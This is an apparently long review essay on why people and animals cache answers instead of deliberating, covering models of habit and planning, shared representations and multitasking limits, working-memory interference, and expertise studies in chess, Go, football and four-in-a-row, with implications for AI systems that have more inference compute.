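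The two models differ on how rats choose between two levers that bring different foods. In one such experiment, rats continued to respond to a loss of a food's value even after long training. Daw and colleagues attribute this to the rats' experience being spread over more actions, which leaves their stored values less certain. Keramati and colleagues argue that because the two foods were equally attractive, a small error in either stored value could lead to the wrong choice. They predict that rats would stop planning if one food were clearly better. In Daw and colleagues' earlier model, the relative value of the foods does not affect which system takes control.

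Perfectly accurate planning is unrealistic, and Keramati and colleagues call it their most challenging assumption. The assumption is useful here because it removes the earlier model's reason for caching and leaves only the time that planning takes. Even an animal that never made a planning mistake would do better to use stored values much of the time. The simulations cannot establish that real rats cache for this reason, because both models reproduce the main result.

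Time also affects whether people use outdated responses. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised pressing four keys in response to four stimuli over 4,000 trials, and another for only about 40. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. When people had to respond very quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did not differ. The group with more practice had evidently kept the old responses along with the new ones, but needed only a fraction of a second to avoid using them.

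### A break-even rule

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and measures everything in one unit, such as cents.

Suppose that a question comes up n times. Working out the answer each time costs c_d, so deliberation costs n × c_d in total. A system that caches pays a learning cost K once, and then a retrieval cost c_r at each use. It also runs a risk. If p is the chance that the stored answer is out of date and L is the loss from acting on an outdated answer, the expected loss per use is pL. Caching therefore costs K + n(c_r + pL) in total, and it is the cheaper option when

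n(c_d − c_r − pL) > K.

Suppose K = 200, c_d = 10, c_r = 1 and pL = 2. Each use of the stored answer saves 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and 200/7 is about 28.6, so caching saves money overall from 29 uses. Now suppose all computation becomes ten times cheaper, which reduces K to 20, c_d to 1 and c_r to 0.1. The expected loss pL remains 2, because cheaper computation doesn't reduce the harm a wrong diagnosis does to a patient. Each use of the stored answer now saves 1 − 0.1 − 2 = −1.1, which is a loss, so caching never saves money however often the answer is used.

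If the stored answer never goes out of date, pL is zero. At the original prices, each use saves 9, so caching produces a net saving from the 23rd use. When computation is ten times cheaper, each use saves 0.9 and the learning cost is 20, so the threshold is still 23 uses.

| Price of computation | Caching pays from, if pL = 2 | Caching pays from, if pL = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original price | 29 uses | 23 uses |
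| Half | 41 uses | 23 uses |
| A quarter | 201 uses | 23 uses |
| A tenth | never | 23 uses |

When computation takes less time or effort, the case for caching therefore weakens only where stored answers are sometimes wrong. People then have a reason to look up train times again instead of relying on last year's, but not to stop remembering that seven eights are 56. Similarly, under Keramati and colleagues' rule, an animal that can plan faster will plan more often when its stored values might be mistaken, but planning at any speed wastes time if nothing the animal could learn would change its choice.

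This conclusion depends on all computation becoming less demanding together. If deliberation does but learning does not, caching is worthwhile less often, even when stored answers are always right. With c_d at 5 and K still at 200, for example, each use saves 4, so caching gives a net saving only after more than 50 uses. Copying the system has the opposite effect, because uses by every copy count towards n. A question may still be worth caching even if each of a thousand copies handles it only once.

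A system can also check a stored answer before acting on it, as chess masters do. Suppose the expected loss of 2 comes from a 10% chance of losing 20, and a check costing 3 always detects an outdated answer, which the system then replaces by deliberating. Each use costs 1 for retrieval, 3 for the check and, on average, 1 for deliberation. This saves 5 compared with deliberating every time, so caching is worthwhile from 41 uses. These are all computation costs, so the figure remains 41 when computation becomes ten times cheaper. Cheaper computation therefore weakens the case for caching mainly where stored answers are sometimes wrong and the errors are hard to detect without working everything out again.

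The same rule can cover a capacity limit by treating c_d as infinite. For example, few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, whatever the reward. The left-hand side then exceeds K from the first use, and dividing c_d by ten changes nothing. In practice, a person who cannot work out an answer can still guess, so the loss from guessing replaces c_d. Because the rule also covers capacity limits, the experts with small working memories in de Groot's and Ericsson's studies are compatible with both views. Removing the limit would make c_d finite, but whether people would then stop caching depends on how large c_d was and on the other terms in the rule.

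### If the budget is very large

One might object that the computation used to deliberate over a routine question doesn't matter for a system with vast amounts available, just as the price of a sandwich doesn't matter to a billionaire.

The comparison leaves out what else the system could do with the computation. A system that answers ten thousand routine questions from storage has more computation left for a difficult one. If that would improve its answer to the difficult question, there is a reason to store the routine answers even when the hardware is already paid for. The saving would be useless only if the system had no other task on which more computation could help.

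Deliberation also takes time, which a large budget can't eliminate. More processors help when a system can divide up the work, but a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to wait for it. Faster hardware also doesn't necessarily reduce the reward a system gives up while it plans. In Keramati and colleagues' rule, that loss is R × τ, the reward rate multiplied by the planning time. If faster hardware cuts planning time to a tenth but also lets the system earn ten times as much per second, the loss stays the same.

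A system that plans more may also use more stored values. Daw and colleagues note that programs commonly search part of a path and then use a stored value instead of searching the rest. A larger search of this kind stops at more positions and needs a stored value for each.

The objection does succeed for some decisions. A government choosing where to build a dam makes that choice once, can take months over it and could lose a great deal by relying on an outdated rule of thumb. When n is one and pL is very large, deliberation is better for both committees and machines, even when it takes a lot of effort.

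## The view that capacity limits come from sharing representations

Neither explanation so far accounts for the limit itself. People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't plan a shopping list while multiplying large numbers in their heads. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the reason. If the limit has some cause other than size, a very large neural network could have the same limit. The argument from human experts to AI systems would then fail at its fourth premise, that a system with more inference compute is largely free of human limits.

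Many psychologists have explained capacity limits by a central mechanism that can handle only one demanding task at a time. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues defend an alternative that goes back to the 1970s. They argue that demanding tasks interfere with each other because they use the same representations for different purposes. A representation is the pattern of activity with which a brain or network encodes something, such as the colour of an object. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) argue that people do one demanding task at a time because mental control is preventing this interference, not because control is in short supply.

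### How two tasks interfere

Petri and colleagues define a task as a mapping from one kind of input to one kind of output. Reading a word aloud and naming the colour of its ink both produce speech, so nobody can do both at once when the word "red" appears in green. Two tasks that share neither an input nor an output can also interfere with each other, through other tasks the network has learned.

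A small hypothetical network sees a coloured shape and can respond by saying a number or pressing a numbered key. Red things and circles count as 1, and green things and squares as 2. The network has learned four tasks: to say the colour's number, to press the colour's number, to say the shape's number and to press the shape's number. Between input and output, the two colour tasks share a set of hidden units that represents colour, and the two shape tasks share another that represents shape.

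The network is now shown a green circle and has to say the colour's number, 2. The instruction switches on the colour units and the speech output, and the network answers correctly. But if it also has to press the shape's number, 1, at the same time, both sets of hidden units and both outputs are active. The colour units send a 2 to the keys as well as to speech, because the network uses the same units when it has to press the colour's number. The shape units also send a 1 to both outputs. The network has in effect started all four tasks instead of the two it was instructed to do, and if all the connections are equally strong, each output receives as much support for 1 as for 2.

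A network with a separate set of hidden units for each task avoids this crosstalk. The units for saying the colour's number connect only to speech, and the units for pressing the shape's number connect only to the keys, so each output receives one answer. But the network needs more units and has more to learn. Four kinds of input and four kinds of output make 16 possible tasks, which require four sets of hidden units if the tasks share them and 16 if they don't.

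### Faster learning or more tasks at once

Shared units make learning faster because practice at one colour task also improves the representation of colour that the other uses. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a deep convolutional network, a type often used for images. The network received a GPS position and a camera image from a simulated drone over an ocean. It had to report either the location of an object or its type, such as a whale or a boat, from one of these inputs. This gave four tasks, and the network could do at most two of them in one forward pass.

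The researchers first fixed the share of hidden units that the tasks had in common. The more units the tasks shared, the faster the network learned and the more errors it made when it did two tasks at once. Some errors remained even when the tasks shared no units, so something besides this overlap also caused interference. In another experiment, the network began with heavily shared representations but could change them, and up to 90% of its training required it to do two tasks at once. With more of this training, it learned more slowly, and its representations of the tasks became less alike, especially in the later layers.

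Musslick, Cohen and colleagues think that automatization in people is a change of the same kind. Beginners rely on general-purpose representations, which let them learn a new task quickly but keep them from doing much else at the same time. With practice, the task gets its own representations. Logan's theory uses recall to explain why an experienced driver can talk while changing gear. On the shared-representation view, the driver can do both because changing gear no longer uses any representation that talking needs.

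### How quickly parallel capacity falls

Petri and colleagues worked out how much interference matters in a large network, where two tasks picked at random are unlikely to have anything in common. They drew each task as a line from an input to an output. Two tasks conflict if their lines meet at either end, or if a third line joins the input of one to the output of the other, as happened with the green circle. The number of tasks the network can do at once should then be the size of the largest set without a conflict. In 480 small trained networks with 4 to 30 tasks each, this number agreed almost perfectly with the largest number of tasks the network could do together with 90% accuracy.

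Conflicts multiply quickly as sharing grows. If every input and every output belongs to z tasks, each task shares an end with 2(z − 1) others and conflicts through a third task with up to 2(z − 1)² more. The total is

2(z − 1) + 2(z − 1)² = 2z(z − 1).

Without sharing, z is 1 and there are no conflicts. Each task conflicts with up to 4 others when z is 2, up to 12 when z is 3, and up to 24 when z is 4.

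Take a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, each belonging to three tasks, which makes 300 tasks. Someone who could choose freely might pick a task, cross out the 12 that conflict with it, pick another and so on, and would end up with at least 24 tasks that can run together. But tasks usually come up without anyone choosing them to be compatible. If g tasks come up at random, they form g(g − 1)/2 pairs, and a conflict in any pair causes trouble. An approximation in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2021), the published version of the same paper, gives the chance of no conflict as

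(1 − 12/300)^(g(g − 1)/2).

This is about 66% for five tasks, 16% for ten and less than 0.1% for twenty. In a network four times as large with the same degree of sharing, the chance for twenty tasks is about 15%, so quadrupling the network roughly doubles the number of random tasks it can handle. Petri and colleagues find more generally that the maximum number of parallel tasks grows in proportion to the size of the network, but the number to expect in practice grows much more slowly.

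How many tasks a network can do at once depends on the pattern of sharing as well as the amount. For the same average number of conflicts, it can do more if the conflicts are concentrated in some of its tasks. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) derives a trade-off between sharing and multitasking that holds for any architecture, but finds that networks with random-looking connections can do comparatively well.

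These calculations treat two tasks as either compatible or not, but real interference comes in degrees. The trained networks were also tiny. The researchers fixed some connections so that tasks with a common input would share representations, although the 2021 version reports similar results without this constraint. The work shows convincingly that size alone doesn't solve the problem, but how much a brain or a large AI system shares between tasks can't be determined from the mathematics.

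### When separate representations are worth learning

Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, ask when an agent should put up with shared representations. In their model, an agent goes through a long series of trials, each of which requires one or more tasks. With separate representations it does the tasks together and earns one unit for each correct answer. With shared ones it does them in turn and pays for the delay, so that a correct answer earns 1 on the first task, 1 − C on the second, 1 − 2C on the third and so on. In return, it learns faster. The two options are equally good when

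C = 2 × E[n] × (1 − A_sep/A_sh) / E[n(n − 1)].

Here n is the number of tasks on a trial and E[ ] is an average over trials. A_sep and A_sh are the correct answers the agent can expect with separate and with shared representations, measured in trials' worth of answers.

In Sagiv and colleagues' simulations, 70% of trials require one task, and 10% each require two, three and four. The average of n is then 1.6 and the average of n(n − 1) is 2. Suppose the agent has 1,000 trials, and needs about 200 of them to become good with shared representations or about 400 with separate ones. It can expect about 800 trials' worth of correct answers with shared representations and 600 with separate ones. The two options are equal when C, the penalty for delay, is 1.6 × (1 − 600/800), or 0.4, and separate representations are worth learning only if C is higher. If the agent also has a mild preference for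 early rewards, they put the threshold at about 0.75.

The threshold depends heavily on the number of trials. With 10,000 trials and no preference for early rewards, it is 1.6 × (1 − 9,600/9,800), or about 0.03, so even a slight delay justifies separation. The model therefore implies that people should use shared representations for a new skill and develop separate ones for a skill they will use for years, which roughly matches automatization. This trade-off also resembles the break-even rule for caching, since the agent learns more slowly at first but benefits at every later use.

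Sagiv and colleagues assume that sharing speeds up learning, but the drone network provides some independent evidence that it does. Ravi and colleagues also built a program that selects how to train such a network without knowing the penalty for delay in advance. Over 5,000 trials, it usually earned nearly as much reward as the better of the two fixed strategies, and it selected training on one task at a time less often as the penalty for delay increased.

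### Keeping several items apart

George Miller noticed that people have similar limits when they remember digits, identify tones and estimate the number of dots in a display, but he suspected that the similarity was a coincidence. *No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, makes the related argument that all of these limits are a consequence of being able to generalize.

Their example is the task with coloured squares that Cowan and others use to measure working memory. Someone who can distinguish ten colours and ten places might have a separate code for each of the 100 combinations, but combining ten codes for colours with ten for places requires only 20. These codes are compositional, so people can use them to represent combinations they have never seen before. With two squares, however, the active codes might be red, green, left and right, and the red square could be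 on either side. The person also has to record which colour goes with which place, which psychologists call the binding problem. Every additional square requires another link between codes from the same small set, and the links begin to interfere. Using similar codes for similar things helps people apply what they know about red to orange, but it also makes the two easier to confuse.

This fits Oberauer's finding that people who make errors on word lists mostly confuse one listed word with another. It also suggests that a chunk might be a single code for a combination of items. Frankland and colleagues think people eventually acquire such a code for a combination they meet often, and can then hold it without linking its parts afresh each time. A code for a familiar running time would have helped SF with digits but not with consonants. The working-memory view explains SF's results equally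 well, so those results can't show where the limit comes from. As further evidence, Frankland and colleagues offer a simulation in which their neural network estimated the number of items in a display. Its errors rose abruptly at three or four items, much as people's do.

More recently, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, calculated what similar codes cost. In their simplest model, a network treats everything within a certain distance of an item as equally similar to it, and everything further away as equally different. Let b be the share of all possible items that lie within that distance. To measure identification, they show the network n items and then one of them again, and ask which it was. The network has to guess among all the items that seem similar, so it is right with probability

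(1 − (1 − b)^n) / (nb).

Generalization is measured by showing the system two items, then a new one, and asking which of the two is closer to the new one. If the items are evenly spread, the system answers correctly with probability 1/2 + b − b².

| Share of items that seem similar (b) | Generalization, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 4 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
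| 10% | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| 25% | 69% | 88% | 68% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% |

The network that generalizes best, with b at 50%, correctly identifies only one item in four when it has to distinguish eight. Nurisso and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a network trained on photographs of birds. The more its training rewarded it for judging which species were closely related, the worse it became at telling the species apart. But their theory doesn't cover compositional codes, so it supports Frankland and colleagues' claim about similarity but doesn't test their argument about binding.

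### Decay, limited resources and interference

Psychologists have three main explanations of why working memory is limited. In decay theories, memories fade within seconds unless the person rehearses them, so people can hold only as much as they can rehearse in time. In resource theories, memories use up a limited resource, which can be a set of slots. According to interference theories, memories disrupt one another but don't fade by themselves or use up a resource.

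In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) compared these explanations against the same findings on how accuracy falls as people hold more items, how delays and distracting tasks affect memory, and how people's scores on different tests correlate. They concluded that decay can't explain the limit, at least for verbal material. Resource theories remain possible but have trouble with several findings. Interference theories also have difficulties, but explain the findings best.

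That is good support for the idea that interference limits working memory, but weaker support for the reason Frankland and colleagues give for it. Memories could interfere even if the brain gained nothing from sharing representations. The interference and resource explanations are also compatible, since Frankland and colleagues accept that a brain might reduce confusion by using longer codes, which would take more energy.

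The three explanations have different consequences for machines. If human limits come from decay, there is no reason to expect the same limits in a language model, because text in its context window doesn't fade while it works. If they come from a shortage of some resource, a developer may be able to give a model more of it. Interference is harder to remove, because the shared representations that cause it also help a network deal with new tasks.

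### Separate copies and one thing at a time

More inference compute does not by itself remove interference. A network that runs again on the same input uses the same shared representations, so it may repeat the same confusion in every answer. Frankland and colleagues expect large models, like people, to have trouble with several unfamiliar items at once, and they cite one experiment in which models that handle both images and text had this trouble.

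On this view, people avoid interference by taking things one at a time. Extra computation can help an AI system if the system uses it to do the same. A diagnostic system that might mix up five similar patients could use its chain of thought to consider each patient in turn.

Machines, unlike people, can also be copied. Ravi and colleagues point out that several copies of a network can each do a different task without interfering. They call this inefficient, because the memory and computation required grow with the number of tasks. But this requirement is not a capacity limit, and a developer who already runs many copies may easily meet it. The fourth premise of the argument from human experts therefore holds in a weaker form. An AI system may have a limit like the human one within a single forward pass, but it can often get around that limit by using more memory and computation.

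Copies are less useful when a decision depends on many items together. Comparing every pair of patients takes 10 comparisons for 5 patients but 1,225 for 50, and the system still has to combine the results.

A machine that can do tasks in turn very quickly also has less reason to develop separate representations for them. In Sagiv and colleagues' model, a low C favours sharing, so fast hardware would weaken this particular reason to automatize. But a widely used AI system handles far more cases than any person, and the threshold for separating representations falls as the number of trials rises. In the example above, an agent with a C of 0.1 should keep its representations shared if it expects 1,000 trials and separate them if it expects 10,000.

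## Whether human caching follows working-memory limits

If people cache because working memory is small, they should rely more on stored answers when another task occupies it. Experiments support this, at least for people new to a task. Differences in capacity between people should also matter less after long practice, because they will be relying on stored patterns instead, but practice often leaves the effect of capacity about as large as before. Finally, experts should deliberate less than beginners because they have stored the most, but people learning an unfamiliar board game looked further ahead as they improved.

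### Planning with something else in mind

Many experiments on stored values and planning use the two-step task. On each trial, a person chooses between two abstract pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to one pair of pictures, X, on 70% of trials and to another pair, Y, on the other 30%. For B, the percentages are reversed. The person then chooses a picture from the pair that appears and either wins a coin or gets nothing. The chance of winning with each of these four pictures drifts over time, so the person has to keep learning.

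The rare transitions show how people choose. Suppose that someone picks A, lands unexpectedly in Y and wins a coin. A person who relies on stored values now has a better opinion of A and tends to pick it again. A person who plans will notice that B is the better way to reach Y. If the best picture in Y pays off 60% of the time and the best one in X 40%, the chances of winning are

A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46
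B: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

so the planner switches to B. Most people fall somewhere in between. Researchers therefore estimate a weight w from each person's choices, and treat the value of a picture as w times its planned value plus 1 − w times its stored value. A pure planner has a w of 1, and someone who uses only stored values has a w of 0.

In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) found that people relied more on stored values when they made such choices while doing a demanding second task. In the version of this task that later researchers adopted, two digits flash above the pictures for a fifth of a second, for instance a small 8 and a large 3. At the end of the trial, the word SIZE or VALUE appears, and the person has to say which side had the larger digit in that sense. The person therefore has to remember the digits and their sizes while choosing between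 the pictures.

Both the working-memory view and the amortization view predict the shift that *The Curse of Planning* reports. A second task may leave too little working memory for planning, but it also gives people a reason to plan less, since concentrating on the pictures makes them more likely to forget the digits. Either effect favors caching under the break-even rule. The task itself is also a problem because, according to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, people who plan in the standard two-step task earn hardly any more than people who use stored values. The experiment therefore can't show what people would do if planning earned them much more.

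Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, tested whether practice changes the effect. One group of 22 people did the two-step task on three consecutive days and had to remember digits in some blocks every day. Another group of 23 practised for two days without digits and had to remember them only on the third. On the first day, remembering digits lowered w by 0.12 on average. On the third day, the group that had practised without digits had about the same w whether or not they had to remember digits. In the group that had digits every day, w on the trials with digits rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third.

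Trained people thus seemed able to plan while their working memory was busy. If planning in a familiar situation needs little working memory, a small working memory is not much of a reason to stop planning there. But Economides and colleagues acknowledge that the trained people may not have been planning in the ordinary sense. At the end of each trial, they may have worked out the consequences of the result and stored the updated value for the next choice. Or they may have learned a shortcut that is hard to distinguish from planning, such as crediting the other picture after a rare transition. Both would be forms of caching, because the person stores either the result of deliberation or a rule that makes deliberation unnecessary.

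The result also has practical weaknesses. Economides and colleagues recruited 65 people and excluded 20, 16 of them for getting too many of the digits wrong, so the findings describe people who could manage both tasks. Even after training, the digits made people respond less to recent rewards and choose more erratically. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* describes a later experiment with more practice, 1,005 trials over five days spaced a week apart, but no second task. Training made little difference to that balance. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Economides and colleagues had also found only a moderate change on trials without digits.

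A more serious worry is that the two-step task may not reliably measure planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared patients who had damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes with other patients and healthy people. In a board game, those with this damage looked less far ahead and missed more. In the two-step task, no group, including the healthy people, showed any sign of planning.

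### Learning three answers or six

The two-step experiments measure which answers people use, but to find out why people cache, it is more useful to compare how much they store when working memory is sufficient for the task and when it isn't. In *The Tortoise and the Hare*, Collins (2018) measured this with 85 students, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each picture in a set. Some sets had three pictures, few enough to keep in working memory, and others had six, too many for most people. Each picture appeared about 13 times. After about 11 minutes on an unrelated memory task, the students took a surprise test on 54 of the pictures, without feedback.

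The students learned the sets of three faster and made fewer mistakes on them by the end of practice. In the surprise test, however, 58 of the 85 did better on pictures from the sets of six. The difference was even clearer when Collins counted only pictures that a student had answered correctly on each of the last six occasions, which meant that the students had known the answers from both set sizes equally well at the end of practice.

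Collins explains this with a model in which people build up stored values through surprise, meaning the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. The expectation comes partly from working memory:

surprise = r − [ηW + (1 − η)Q].

Here r is the reward, W is the reward that working memory predicts, Q is the stored value, and η is the share of the expectation that comes from working memory. Suppose a student has pressed the right key once before. Working memory predicts a reward of 1, but the stored value is only 0.3. In a small set, where η might be 0.8, the student expects 0.86, so a reward of 1 produces a surprise of 0.14. In a large set, where η might be 0.3, the student expects 0.51, so the surprise is 0.49. The same correct answer therefore adds 3.5 times as much to the stored value in the large set as in the small one.

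Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what causes caching, and at first sight it supports the working-memory view, because people stored less when working memory was enough for the task. If the model is right, a person with a much larger working memory would store less from the same amount of practice, but would still store something as long as part of the expectation came from the stored value.

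However, Collins doesn't suggest that people store less because they have less need to. She finds it puzzling that working memory weakens one of people's most robust ways of learning. This weakening might keep people flexible when situations change quickly, or it might be a side effect of how the brain combines the two kinds of memory. The students' choices also fit a model in which working memory slows the learning of stored values, although Collins's recordings of brain activity fit the account based on surprise better.

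Timing may also have contributed. In a set of three, the same picture came back within six trials, but in a set of six the gap could be as long as twelve, and people generally remember things better when they space out their practice. *From Learning to Retention* reports an experiment that varied set size and the time between trials separately, and found that larger sets made memory worse while longer intervals made it better. The proposed explanation is that working memory helps people form lasting memories if they have enough time. If so, someone with a larger working memory might well cache more. The results of the two experiments conflict, so it is too early to conclude that people store things because working memory has run out.

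### Whether capacity matters less after practice

Ericsson's theory of long-term working memory implies that experts can get around the limits of ordinary working memory in their own field, an idea psychologists call the *circumvention-of-limits hypothesis*. If it is correct, working-memory capacity should make a large difference to how well people play the piano after one year and very little after twenty. Statistically, capacity and practice should interact. If their effects are only additive, capacity helps experts as much as beginners.

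Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, review many studies of this question. In one, Elizabeth Meinz and Hambrick asked pianists how much they had practised, measured their working-memory capacity, and had them sight-read (play unfamiliar music from the page). Practice accounted for 45% of the variation in how well they played, and capacity accounted for another 7.4% (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.27). Capacity mattered about equally to pianists with little practice and those with a great deal. The researchers found the same pattern in 155 students who played poker. Knowledge of the game accounted for about 36% of the variation in skills such as judging the strength of a hand, and capacity added 7%, with about the same effect for knowledgeable players as for others. *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge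 in Skilled Performance* concludes more generally that working-memory capacity still predicts performance among very experienced people.

The evidence from chess seems to favour the opposite conclusion. Across 19 studies, the correlation between chess skill and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was 0.33 for unranked players and 0.10 for ranked ones. But nearly all the unranked players were young people, while nearly all the ranked ones were adults. The studies also used chess tests to measure the skill of unranked players and tournament ratings for ranked ones. Either difference could explain the gap. Fluid intelligence is also closely related to working-memory capacity, but not identical to it.

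In a study of 263 Go players, fluid intelligence correlated with how well players chose moves in positions they had not seen before. The correlation was about 0.21 for beginners, 0.33 for intermediate players, 0.27 for experts and 0.18 for professionals. These figures don't differ reliably, especially as there were only 20 professionals. But fluid intelligence had almost no correlation with the players' rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that skilled players can steer real games towards positions they know. If so, experts depend less on general ability partly because they steer towards problems they already have stored answers to.

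Two other studies do support the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis. Hambrick and another group of colleagues tested people on mapping the bedrock of an area. Visuospatial ability predicted performance among those who knew little geology, but not among those who knew a lot. In a study of pilots, working-memory capacity had less effect on the more skilled pilots' awareness of the flight situation.

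Hambrick's group proposed that the results depend on whether the task changes while a person is doing it. A geologist's evidence stays where it is, so an expert has time to match it to known patterns, store an intermediate conclusion and come back to it later. Working memory never has to hold much. In a task that changes continuously, the situation may be different before the expert can store it, so the expert has to track the changes in working memory. Sight-reading fits this proposal, because the pianist has to read the next bar while playing the current one. The results for poker and flying fit less well. Judging a poker hand doesn't seem to involve much change, but capacity mattered for knowledgeable players too. Flying involves a great deal of change, but skill reduced the effect of capacity. That result may depend on how closely the test resembled a real flight.

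In 2023, psychologists reported a larger study of football, a task in which the situation keeps changing. They recruited 129 men: 42 professionals in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, 46 amateurs and 41 recreational players. The men watched clips from real matches, each two to four and a half seconds long, then had to choose quickly the better of two options for the player with the ball, such as a pass or a shot. They also took two tests of working-memory capacity, which required them to remember letters or positions while doing sums or judging whether figures were symmetrical.

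The professionals took about 595 milliseconds to decide, the amateurs 658 and the recreational players 757, and the professionals were also the most accurate. The groups did not differ reliably in working-memory capacity, so capacity probably doesn't explain the professionals' advantage. Within the groups, men with more capacity decided faster. When the researchers played distracting words through headphones, these men were also more accurate. The researchers found no sign that capacity mattered less for professionals. A statistical comparison favoured an equal effect at all skill levels over an unequal one by about 12 to 1 for speed, and by more than 17 to 1 with the distraction.

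This is fairly good evidence that practice doesn't free people from relying on working memory in fast-changing tasks. Stored patterns make a professional footballer much better, but he still has to keep track of where everyone is now. For slower tasks, where experts have time to use what they have stored, there is less evidence and it is mixed.

These studies can't show why people cache in the first place, because everyone in them had a small working memory and nobody could hold fifty chunks. There is also little sign that people practise to make up for a small working memory. Capacity and practice were almost unrelated among the pianists, but this is weak evidence because people with less capacity might have more reason to practise and also be more likely to give up.

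### How far ahead players look

Later work has complicated de Groot's finding that strong chess players search no more than weaker ones. For instance, Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet reported in 2004 that skilled players search more and deeper. The disagreement has lasted partly because chess is so complex that researchers can't easily infer from a player's moves how far ahead the player looked.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion (1.2 × 10^16) possible unfinished positions, so nobody can memorise the right move for each.

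The researchers wrote a program that plays in roughly the way they think people do. It quickly estimates how good a position is by counting familiar features, such as three pieces in a line, and giving each a weight. It then extends the most promising line of play by one move, estimates the new positions, drops the lines that look bad, and repeats these steps until it chooses a move. It also occasionally overlooks a feature at random. The researchers adjust the program to predict a particular person's moves as well as possible, which lets them estimate the person's planning depth, how often they overlook features, and how accurate their quick estimates are.

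The program predicted about 41% of people's moves exactly, far better than chance. It also predicted, less precisely, how long people would take and where on the board they would look. When people who knew the game tried to tell its play from human play, they were right only 55% of the time.

In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results, rose by 90 points, which corresponds to scoring about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' quick estimates became slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. The remaining 15 or so points came from something else. Planning depth increased by about one move, and this wasn't simply because people took more time, since they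 played faster in the later sessions.

A larger test used data from a mobile app version of the game. Among 1,000 randomly selected users who had played at least 100 games, playing strength again rose by about 90 points, planning depth increased by nearly one move, and oversights became less common. Quick estimates also improved in this group, because the app users began with less accurate estimates than the people in the laboratory and had more to learn.

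These results count against the simplest version of the working-memory view, in which stored patterns replace deliberation, because players deliberated more deeply as they improved. They still used patterns, however. In another experiment, better players were also better at reconstructing positions from memory, specifically the features that the program uses to judge a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice sharpens players' recognition of these features, letting them judge more positions in the same time and look further ahead. On this explanation, caching makes each step of deliberation faster, and players use at least some of the time saved to take more steps.

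The improvement is hard to divide between caching and deliberation. The researchers count fewer oversights as better attention, but a player might stop overlooking a threat because a pattern has become so familiar that it stands out, which would be caching. The 46 points could therefore come from either caching or deliberation, and even the 36 points for deeper planning may depend on faster recognition.

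The estimates of depth also need some care, because the program fits most people best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. One reason is that the program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people tend to stop at a sensible point. When the researchers gave it a better rule for stopping, the estimated depths fell but still increased with practice. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the players, and explained people's play and judgements well with a model that looks only one move ahead. That makes it plausible that beginners plan very little, but the two models measure depth differently, so subtracting one from five would not show that practice adds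 four moves.

In the experiment on time limits, another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead, as they should if the measure of planning is sound, but they didn't play any better. Under the model, this is because they also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra planning.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to the debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead, and note that the game is relatively simple. That simplicity may limit how far the result extends. A few obvious features are enough to judge a position in four-in-a-row, and the laboratory participants had roughly the right idea of them from the start, whereas a chess player may need years to learn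 which pawn structures are weak. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts in chess or Go also benefit from better knowledge of such features. The best players in their study had also played for hours, while chess masters have played for thousands. So the result shows that people can start to plan more deeply as they learn, but not whether they continue to do so all the way to mastery.

### Chess against the clock

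Researchers can study real chess experts by limiting their time to think. If experts rely mainly on recognition, which is fast, time pressure should harm their play less than that of weaker players.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, chose two positions that had come up thousands of times on the website Lichess, late enough in the game that players were unlikely to be following a memorised opening. To measure how much thinking was worth in each, they compared the moves a strong chess program chose after looking one step ahead and after looking 15 steps ahead. In one position the two moves were the same, so thinking gained nothing. In the other, the move from the deeper search raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. They had more than 12,000 human moves from each position, from games in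 which players started with between one and 15 minutes.

Players with more time on the clock thought for longer, particularly in the position where thinking was worthwhile, and they also found better moves there. Weaker players improved the most. Stronger players improved too, but they already chose quite good moves in the fastest games. Where thinking didn't help, stronger players moved faster than weaker ones and still chose better moves.

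Recognition is probably replacing deliberation here to some extent. But a strong player who finds a good move in a few seconds may have recognised it or calculated it quickly, and the time alone doesn't show which. Two positions is also a very small sample. And people choose whether to play fast or slow games, so those who play one-minute chess may be better at it for other reasons.

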